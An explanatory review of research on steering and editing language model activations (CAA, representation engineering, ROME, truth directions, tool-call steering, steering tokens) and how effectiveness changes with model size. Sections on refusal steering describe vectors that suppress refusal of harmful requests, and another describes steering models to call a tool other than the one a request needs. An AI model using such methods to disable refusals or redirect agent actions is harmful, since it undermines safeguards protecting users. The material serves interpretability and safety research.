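# Steering and editing language models as they grow larger

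## How models are steered and edited, and what "easier to steer" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Researchers can change its responses by training it further, by writing instructions into its prompt, or by intervening on its internals through steering or knowledge editing. *Steering* means adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights, to push the output toward some behaviour, such as refusing requests or agreeing with the user. *Knowledge editing* means rewriting a few of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Early demonstrations of both used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Models have since grown far larger, and published results disagree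 on whether the techniques work better, worse or equally well as model size increases.

### Tokens, layers and size

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, averages about 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model turns each token into a vector and passes it up through a stack of layers. What travels upward at each token position is the *residual stream*, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one step of this as

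$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$. $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from its MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Since layers only add to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 13 reaches every later layer. Those layers can use it, be unaffected by it, or add something that cancels it, and much of the dispute about model size is about which of these happens.

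"Size" usually means the number of parameters, but it can also mean the number of layers or the width of the residual stream, which is how many numbers the running vector holds. Within a family, these grow together. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the 70-billion model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and the 405-billion model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The 70-billion model is 2.5 times as deep and twice as wide as the 8-billion model, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference mattered. Training also varies. Meta used a lower peak learning rate for each larger Llama 3 model, and Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) caution in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that the sizes of Qwen3, another open family, are separate training runs and not one model rescaled.

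The comparisons also leave out the largest models. Wu and colleagues covered 17 models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and most other studies stop at about 70 billion, less than a fifth the size of the largest Llama 3 model. None of these studies directly measured the frontier models of 2026.

### Contrastive activation addition

Many of the size comparisons use one steering method, *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. Its forerunner, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes, takes a single pair of prompts with opposite meanings, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracts the activations of one from those of the other. One pair gives a noisy vector, because the two prompts differ in more than the intended property. CAA averages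 over hundreds of pairs:

1. Collect paired examples. In one pair, a question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Option A consents and option B refuses. The positive example ends with "(A)", the negative with "(B)", and everything before the letter is identical.
2. Run the model on both and record the residual stream at a chosen layer $L$, at the answer letter, which is the last token.
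3. Subtract the negative from the positive and average over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector:

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

4. While the model answers new questions, add the vector to the residual stream at layer $L$, after multiplying it by a steering strength $\alpha$:

$$h'_L = h_L + \alpha\, v_L$$

In these formulas, $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ the question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ the two answer letters, and $a_L$ the recorded activation. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. The layer and strength together are the *operating point*, and researchers find a good one by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

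On the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction from developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of 1, and lowered it to 0.45 at a strength of −1. Adding the vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 when it should have raised it. The sycophancy vector did work on free text in the 7-billion-parameter model, which praised a plan to eat dessert at every meal when the researchers added the vector and advised against the plan when they subtracted it.

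Even implementations of CAA differ in where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token position after the user's prompt, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last one.

### Adding a direction and removing one

CAA belongs to a wider practice that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named and set out. *Representation engineering* means reading and changing a model's behaviour through directions in its activations, where a direction is a line in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. To read, a researcher measures how far an activation lies along the direction, for instance to tell whether the model is processing a true statement or a false one. To control, the researcher changes the activation. Two of the operations in Zou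 and colleagues are easy to confuse:

$$\text{add or subtract:}\quad R' = R \pm v \qquad\qquad \text{project out:}\quad R' = R - \frac{R^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Subtracting a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while projecting out a direction removes however much of it each activation contains. For example, if two inputs have activations with components of 5 and 0.5 along a direction of length 1, subtracting twice the direction leaves 3 and −1.5. The first input still has plenty of the concept, and the second now has the opposite of it. Projection reduces both components to zero.

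Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model needs it for that behaviour. Zou and colleagues compare the removal test to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers observe what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged.

### Editing a fact

An edit to a model's weights lasts, whereas steering works only while the researcher keeps adding the vector. Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME and tested it with false facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME changes one weight matrix in one middle layer, and it calculates the change to disturb the layer's other stored associations as little as possible.

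Three scores measure whether an edit worked. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates them with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. *Edit success* measures whether the model, given "The Eiffel Tower is in", now rates Rome as more likely than Paris. *Generalization* measures the same for a rewording, such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is". *Locality* measures whether unrelated answers stay the same, for example whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris.

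Other papers use different names for these measures. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) calls edit success "reliability", and Meng and colleagues use efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) uses "edit success" to mean reliability and generalization combined, which is a harder test. The threshold for success also varies. In the Eiffel Tower test, the model only has to rate Rome as more likely than Paris, while in another benchmark that Meng and colleagues ran, the new answer has to be the most likely of all.

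A method can score perfectly on one measure and badly on another. Meng and colleagues tested three editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and all three had about the same edit success. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded on every edit and carried over to 96.6% of reworded prompts (generalization), but the fine-tuned model got only 10.3% of neighbouring facts right (locality), against 83.0% before the edit. A constrained form of fine-tuning kept locality at 78.6% but carried over to only 47.9% of reworded prompts. ROME scored 99.9% on edit success, 99.1% on generalization and 78.9% on locality.

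Locality scores depend heavily on which other facts the researchers ask about. When Meng and colleagues drew the unrelated questions from a large general pool, editing GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning lowered the share of correct answers only slightly, from 24.2% to 23.2%. When they asked about similar subjects, that share fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

### Four meanings of "easier to steer"

Steering has no agreed set of scores like these, and researchers who call one model easier to steer than another may mean any of four things.

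"Easier to steer" may mean a larger peak effect, which is the most that a vector can shift the behaviour at any strength. As the strength rises, the behaviour shifts further until the vector starts to degrade the output, and then the effect shrinks. Wu and colleagues found this inverted U in Qwen3 models once they put strength on a common scale.

"Easier to steer" may instead mean that a model reaches its peak effect at a lower steering strength, regardless of how large that effect is.

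A third meaning is that fewer inputs move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour, then fitted a straight line through the seven points and called its slope the *steerability*. They did this for individual inputs as well as for averages. The slopes varied widely between inputs, and in several of their 40 datasets almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. This can't be seen from the average, because a modest mean shift can come from every input moving a little or from most inputs moving a lot while the rest move the wrong way.

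Finally, they may mean less damage to other abilities. The usual check is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues reported no significant effect on it: the 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But they had cut each question to two options, so guessing scores 0.5. A fall from 0.63 to 0.57 therefore removes nearly half of the margin over chance, which does not seem minimal.

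The figures below are invented. They show how one model can win on some of these meanings and lose on the others.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in answers that show the behaviour | 25 points | 35 points |
| Strength at which that rise occurs | 2 | 6 |
| Inputs that move the wrong way | 30% | 15% |
| Loss on a general-knowledge test at that strength | 2 points | 7 points |

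The larger model has the higher peak and is more reliable across inputs, but the smaller one needs less strength and loses less knowledge. A study that reported only one row could conclude that either model is easier to steer, depending on the row. The strengths are also hard to compare. If the larger model's residual stream is three times as long, a strength of 6 there may be no bigger a push than a strength of 2 in the smaller model, so Wu and colleagues use *relative strength*, the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of the stream.

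*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared steering in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, averaging over many behaviours. The peak effect was the same in both, but steering helped only up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger. On open questions, the larger model's answers stayed coherent for longer as the strength rose, although the judge was Llama 3 70B itself. But on MMLU, with vectors built from 89 examples and a strength of 2, the smaller model scored 3.7% above its unsteered baseline and the larger one 8.4% below. The paper's main finding, that larger models better resist damage from steering, rests on the coherence ratings.

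The choice of behaviour can matter more than the choice of model. Tan and colleagues found that the datasets that steered well in Llama 2 7B mostly steered well in Qwen 1.5 14B too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This comparison covers only two models, and neither is large.

### Two rival predictions

One argument for why larger models should be easier to steer is that their directions are cleaner. A wider residual stream has more dimensions in which to separate concepts, and a more capable model represents those concepts better, so a vector built from contrast pairs should capture the intended behaviour and little else. Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that larger models have better internal models of truth.

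Concepts with cleaner directions tend to be easier to steer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of how well a concept separates in the activations correlate with steerability across model families, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links steerability to how closely the differences from individual pairs agree in direction. Both results compare concepts or datasets, so they give little evidence about the effect of model size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares models in the open Pythia family and finds 5 steerable concepts out of 23 at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion, with a plateau from 2.8 billion upward.

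The opposing argument is that larger models may be harder to steer because of *redundancy*, where several directions or components carry a behaviour and each can produce it without the others. A larger model has more layers and components, so it has more room for duplicates, and changing one may leave the rest working as before. Zou and colleagues cite evidence that some image-recognition networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers, and that language models have similar properties. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trend we would expect from redundancy. On questions about refusal, CAA grew less effective as model size increased from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

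Both predictions can be true of the same model. A behaviour might have a sharply defined direction and also several working copies of it. Adding the vector would then work well, while projecting it out would change almost nothing.

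## The case that larger models are easier to steer

Larger models may be easier to steer because their directions for concepts are cleaner. This argument depends on two claims: a single direction represents a concept in more kinds of sentences as models grow, and steering works better when such a direction exists. If both are true, a vector that works on only some inputs in a small model should work on most inputs in a large one. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from research on how models represent truth.

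### Truth in three sizes of Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran Llama 2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They grouped the statements by topic and form, including city locations, Spanish word meanings, number comparisons, and versions of the same statements with "not" added. For each statement, they recorded the residual stream at the closing punctuation mark, where the model appears to store information about the whole statement. They then plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the points vary most.

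In the plots for the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was the opposite of that for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both groups.

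Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent features that often accompany truth, while larger models represent something closer to truth itself. Smaller models might, for example, represent how closely the things mentioned in a statement are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated, so a direction for association would classify both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true, although the second is false.

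They also trained linear probes, classifiers that read a property from activations along a single direction. A probe trained on one group of statements that also works on the others has probably found something general. The probes transferred better in the larger models. At 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements, which would be unlikely if they had relied on some quirk of number words.

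The step from reading to steering has weaker support. Marks and Tegmark tested it only at 13 and 70 billion parameters, by asking the model to label vocabulary statements as TRUE or FALSE while they added a truth direction to its activations. They scored the result as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Here $PD$ is the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. $PD^+$ is its average over true statements, $PD^-$ its average over false ones, and $PD^-_*$ its average over false ones with the direction added. A score of 0 means adding the direction had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model then labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones.

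They compared several ways of finding the direction. Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates the two classes. The mean difference subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which is similar to how CAA builds its vectors.

| Statements used to find the direction | Logistic regression, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mean difference, 13B | Mean difference, 70B |
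|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Logistic regression improved with size on every row. The mean difference improved only on the row that mixes "larger than" with "smaller than", probably because the two groups point in opposite directions in the 13-billion model and partly cancel when averaged, but point the same way in the 70-billion model. The best vector for the smaller model was about as strong as the best one for the larger model (0.85 against 0.81). The larger model's results depended less on the choice of training statements. With the mean difference, its scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, while the smaller model's ranged from 0.26 to 0.85.

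It is also unclear from this test whether the vectors were steering truth or text probability. A mean-difference direction built by contrasting likely and unlikely last words, in text with no factual content, scored 0.70 at 13 billion parameters and 0.68 at 70 billion. Among the vocabulary statements, truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, so a vector for text probability would also do well here.

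### How a truth direction forms

Later work has looked at why a model would develop such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that false statements tend to appear together. In a corpus of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that tracks whether the text so far has been accurate can therefore predict the next words better.

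They tested this idea on a one-layer transformer. Each four-token training sequence contained a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. The two attributes were either both correct or both random. The model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear separation between true and false sequences appeared only after about 7,500.

In a simplified version of this model, they could work out how the separation arises. After reading subject $x$ and attribute $y$, the layer adds this vector to the residual stream:

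$$\big(c_1\, s_{\text{owner}(y)} - c_2\, s_x\big) + \big(c_3\, a_{\text{correct}(x)} - c_4\, a_y\big)$$

The vectors $s$ represent subjects and the vectors $a$ represent attributes. $\text{correct}(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, $\text{owner}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, then $y$ is the correct attribute and $x$ is its owner, so the two terms in each bracket point in opposite directions and largely cancel. If the statement is false, all four terms remain. A true statement therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The model then rescales each vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in position that a single direction can pick out. Without the rescaling, no linear separation appears.

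On this account, size plausibly matters because a model must memorize a fact before it can compare a statement with it, and larger models can memorize more facts. But one layer was enough to produce the direction. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers on sentences about real facts, all three memorized at about the same rate and developed the separation afterwards, so training time may matter as much as size.

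They also tested a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, on statements about which languages people speak. A linear classifier separated true from false with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the mean difference between true and false activations at layer 11 made it more likely again. So a model with 8 billion parameters can have a truth direction clean enough to steer with, at least for one kind of fact.

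Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that they could represent 171 emotion concepts as linear directions in a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that these directions had causal effects on its behaviour. This is evidence that steering can work at that scale, but it doesn't show whether steering works better there than in smaller models.

### From clean directions to reliable steering

The second step of the argument relies on comparing different behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, he measured how well the activations of positive and negative examples separate along the line that joins their averages. Behaviours whose examples separated well could be steered more reliably. A shorter paper, *Understanding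 (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports the same pattern.

Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well on average, and all of them often shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on individual inputs. He thinks this happens because a single added vector is too simple when the model does not represent the behaviour along one coherent direction.

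If other behaviours change as truth did between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, then behaviours that steer unreliably in small models should become steerable in larger ones, as the directions from their examples become more similar. This argument assumes that the link between similar directions and reliable steering, seen across behaviours in one model, also holds across model sizes.

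The argument also holds only if the rest of the model turns the direction that separates two concepts into output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The probes classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. For one task, completing sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the best layer. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can nearly always find some direction that separates two groups, so the better probes of larger models don't establish that the rest of the model uses that direction.

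### The Pythia models

Billa's own measure tries to capture this. A language model's last step is to normalize the residual stream and multiply it by an *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies that step early, at some layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Billa computed the share of prompts for which the top-scoring token is already the right answer:

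$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the residual stream for prompt $i$, and $t_i$ is the prompt's correct answer. The bracket is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

We can expect a link with steering because the model's last step is approximately linear. Adding a vector to the residual stream adds roughly the scores the vector would produce alone, so steering toward a word works if the vector gives that word a high score. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector between even and odd numbers ranks the word "odd" more than 13,000 places down the vocabulary, and adding it has almost no effect.

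Billa applied the measure to five Pythia models, using 23 concepts with two one-word answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and metal or wood. For each concept, he subtracted the average activation for the first answer from the average for the second, added the difference to the model's activations on prompts that called for the first answer, and recorded how much more likely the second became.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
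|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each concept's best logit-lens accuracy | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts that score above 0.1 ("steerable") | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and rise | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A concept counts as "steerable" here if the logit lens finds the right word for more than one prompt in ten at some layer, regardless of whether steering works. The measure also depends heavily on whether the model can answer the question. In Gemma 2 2B, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts the model got right and from 0 to 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. Some of the growth from 5 to 9 may therefore only reflect larger Pythia models answering more of the questions correctly.

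The steering effects are small. An average rise of 0.037 is under 4 percentage points, and even if the other 14 concepts contributed nothing, the nine steerable ones in the largest model would average less than 10 points. Billa correctly describes the increase from 0.011 to 0.037 as roughly 3.4-fold, but that ratio depends on starting from the smallest model. The 410-million-parameter model already reached 0.038, and a model 17 times larger did no better.

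Steering with the vector for continents raised the target word's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.20 in Gemma 2 2B. This result fits the view that size helps, but it covers only one concept in two models from different families. The ranking of concepts by how well they steer changes less between models than the size of the effect does. A concept's logit-lens score in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicts how well it steers in Llama 3.1 8B (rank correlation 0.85).

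### Switching tool calls

The clearest rise in steerability with model size comes from a different task, *tool calling*. A model calls a tool by writing the name of a function, such as one that looks up the weather, and its inputs. Other software then runs the function. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to make models call a different tool from the one the user's request needed.

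The researchers listed 15 tools and averaged the residual stream over two or three example requests for each tool. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering vector, multiplied it by 0.7, and added it once, at the last layer, just before the model wrote the tool's name. A trial succeeded if the model wrote the full name of the target tool. The 15 tools make 210 ordered pairs, and each trial used a request that had not been used to compute the vectors. Without steering, models named the target in at most 3% of trials.

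The table gives the percentage of successful trials on this list and on three lists of real tools. The airline and retail lists come from τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, and the third comes from ToolBench, a collection of software interfaces.

| Model | 15 invented tools | Airline | Retail | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31 | 60 | 7 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 57 | 10 | 37 |
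| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 70 | 47 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78 | 47 | 43 | 33 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 45 | 57 | 23 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 69 | 60 | 37 | 20 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71 | 77 | 50 | 30 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77 | 70 | 77 | 30 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 78 | 60 | 37 | 33 |

On the invented tools, success rises with each step up in model size in both families. It appears to level off, but only because of the tool names. Steering at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes, and four of the 15 tools have names that start with "get". Steering from one of these four to another cannot succeed, because the model would have written "get" anyway. This rules out 12 pairs. From each of the other 11 tools, steering can produce "get", but the model then finishes the name the same way every time, so it can reach at most one of the four. This rules out another 33 pairs and leaves 165 of 210, or 79%. The strongest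 models switched 161 to 163 of those 165, so the test was too easy to show any difference between Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

Counting only the first token of the name removes the ceiling, but it treats the four "get" tools as one. By this measure, Gemma 3 scores 54% at 1 billion parameters, 83% at 4 billion, and 100% at 12 and 27 billion. The base versions of Gemma 3, which have not been trained to follow instructions, stay below 100% and improve with size, from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 48% at 4 billion, 55% at 12 billion and 84% at 27 billion. This may be the study's best evidence that size helps. Qwen 3 is less regular, scoring 92% at 1.7 billion parameters and 88% at 4 billion.

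The differences between neighbouring sizes are uncertain. Each target tool appears in 14 of the 210 pairs, so a few tools with awkward names can move the score a lot. When Wu, Wang and colleagues allowed for this, the margin of error grew to about 20 points either way, which is small enough to separate 31% from 78% but not 73% from 78%. They also used the same steering strength at every size, which may suit some models better than others.

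Results on the real tools show no clear trend with model size. On the airline list, Gemma 3 27B does worse than Gemma 3 1B. On the retail list, the smallest models do worst, but Qwen 3 falls from 77% at 8 billion parameters to 37% at 14 billion. Each figure comes from 30 pairs, so the margin of error is about 17 points. ToolBench's tool names are also a problem, because the tools are grouped by subject and the three in each group share a first token. With steering, Gemma 3 4B and every larger model in that family chose the right group in all 30 pairs but the right tool in only about a third, roughly what picking among the three at random would give.

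The tool results are also limited evidence about size because of the choice of layer. At the last layer, a vector that only raises the score of the target's name did at least as well as the steering vector. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the steering vector does more than this in the middle layers, but they tested this on only three models, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Steering at the last layer also leaves no later layers that could cancel the change. The argument that larger models resist steering is about what later layers do, so the last-layer results can't count against it.

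### Trained steering tokens

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, also report gains with size, using a method that works quite differently from CAA. They train a new token to stand for an instruction, such as answering in French or using 10 to 50 words, and place it after the user's prompt. To train it, they run the same frozen model in two ways. The teacher run includes the instruction in words, and the student run includes only the new token. Training then adjusts the token's vector to bring the two sets of output probabilities together:

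$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, I_b)\;\|\;P_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $I_b$ the instruction in words and $b$ the new token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A second round of training produces a token that joins two behaviours, as "and" joins two instructions.

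CAA adds its vector partway through the model, to positions that already hold other information. A steering token has its own position and passes through every layer, so the model can use it as it would a word. Steering tokens are also trained by directly optimizing the model's output, which CAA doesn't do. With Qwen 3 8B, CAA satisfied two requirements at once in 1.6% of answers, compared with 90.9% for steering tokens on pairs used to train the joining token. CAA's outputs were mostly broken, possibly because the strength was too high.

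The hardest test combined three behaviours, at least one of which the joining token had not been trained on. Steering tokens alone produced all three in 60.7% of answers from Qwen 3 4B, 59.5% from the 8B model and 68.0% from the 14B model. When the tokens were used together with written instructions, the rate rose more steadily, from 58.0% to 62.9% to 69.2%. With two behaviours, the rate for the tokens alone rose from 69.1% to 76.9%, then fell to 75.2%.

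Written instructions improved about as much as the tokens between 8 and 14 billion parameters, gaining 9.3 points on three behaviours compared with 8.5 for the tokens. Since the tokens are trained to imitate the model's response to instructions, a larger model that follows instructions better will produce better tokens, even if its activations are no easier to steer. Radevski and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters and leave open whether the gains continue in frontier models.

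## The case that larger models are harder to steer

When a researcher adds a steering vector 40% of the way up Llama 2, about 19 layers remain above it in the 7-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 70-billion one. Each of those layers can add information that outweighs the vector, and a larger model knows more, so it has more to add. On this view, a vector that redirects a small model has less effect on a large one. Researchers have reported that interventions on refusal, truthful answers and false facts work less well in larger models, which seems to fit this explanation.

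### Refusal in Llama 2

Ali and colleagues ran CAA on the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about harmful requests. In one question the user asks for help stealing money, and the model chooses between declining and offering tips. The researchers built a vector for each layer, added it at every token position of one layer at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. After trying every layer, they took the peak effect in each model and fitted a curve to the three peaks:

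$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Here $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The table works it out for the three models.

| Parameters | Layers | Layers above the 40% point | Peak effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 24 | 0.09 |
| 70 billion | 80 | 48 | 0.08 |

The curve has three free parameters and the study has three models. A curve of this shape can pass exactly through any three points that steadily rise or steadily fall, so the good fit is not evidence that the decline is exponential. Below the range of the data, the curve gives a peak effect of about 1.66 for a 1-billion-parameter model, which is impossible because no probability can change by more than 1. Above 13 billion parameters the curve is almost flat, so even if it were right, a 400-billion-parameter model would be about as easy to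 steer as a 70-billion one.

More than 90% of the drop occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. This fits poorly with the explanation from Ali and colleagues, who suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector through more computation in later layers. They support this with an analogy to human thinking, in which any one thought matters less the longer a person thinks. If extra layers drown out the vector, the biggest loss should come between 13 and 70 billion parameters, where the number of layers doubles. Instead, the first 5 additional layers above the vector come with a loss of about 12 points, and the next 24 with a loss of about 1.

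A difference of 12 points on one behaviour is also not very large, since Hao and colleagues found that peak effects in Llama 3 had a standard deviation of about 10 points across behaviours, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model reached the same peak but needed more strength, so a study that compared the two at one modest strength would find the larger model harder to steer. Ali and colleagues' result may partly reflect their choice of strength, because they leave larger strengths, and adding the vector at several layers at once, to future work. Wu, Zhao and Chen found this problem in other comparisons of model size.

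The larger models may also have responded less to steering because they had less room to change. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at all three sizes. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had already brought these chat models close to maximum refusal. If the larger models refused more often before steering, the same limit would shrink their gains. For example, if steering multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.65 in two models, one that starts at 50% rises to 62%, while one that starts at 90% rises only to 94%.

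*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that steering raised a measure of repetition by 0.142 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model but by 0.058 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. The paper attributes the difference to the smaller model's much lower starting value and recommends also measuring the change on an odds-based scale.

Other model families do not clearly repeat the Llama 2 pattern. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) also found a weaker effect on refusal in the two larger Llama 2 chat models than in the smallest, but no decline in Qwen chat models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports the opposite trend in Gemma 2. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. For each feature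 related to refusal, the researchers looked for the lowest steering strength that changed the model's behaviour by a set amount. At layer 20, 12 of 100 features never produced that change in the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

However, layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model, which has 26 layers, and about halfway through the larger one, which has 42. Moving from layer 20 to layer 22 in the smaller model raised the share of features that never responded from 12% to 27%, so depth could account for much of the difference. The features that did respond also needed a slightly higher average strength in the larger model (4.25 against 3.39), although the median was 3 in both.

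Models differ in more than size. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to seven behaviours, including refusal, in four similarly sized chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The usable range still depended on the model, the behaviour and the layer. Testing one behaviour in three models of one family is therefore not enough to determine how much of a 12-point drop came from size.

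### Truthful answers from 7 to 65 billion parameters

Researchers noticed a limit on truthfulness steering earlier. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced the technique on LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. The method shifts the activations of a limited number of attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer, along directions associated with true answers. It raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

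*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its gold-standard answers include "I have no comment", so a model can score well by not answering. The paper therefore also reports how many answers are both true and informative. The best model of the time, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

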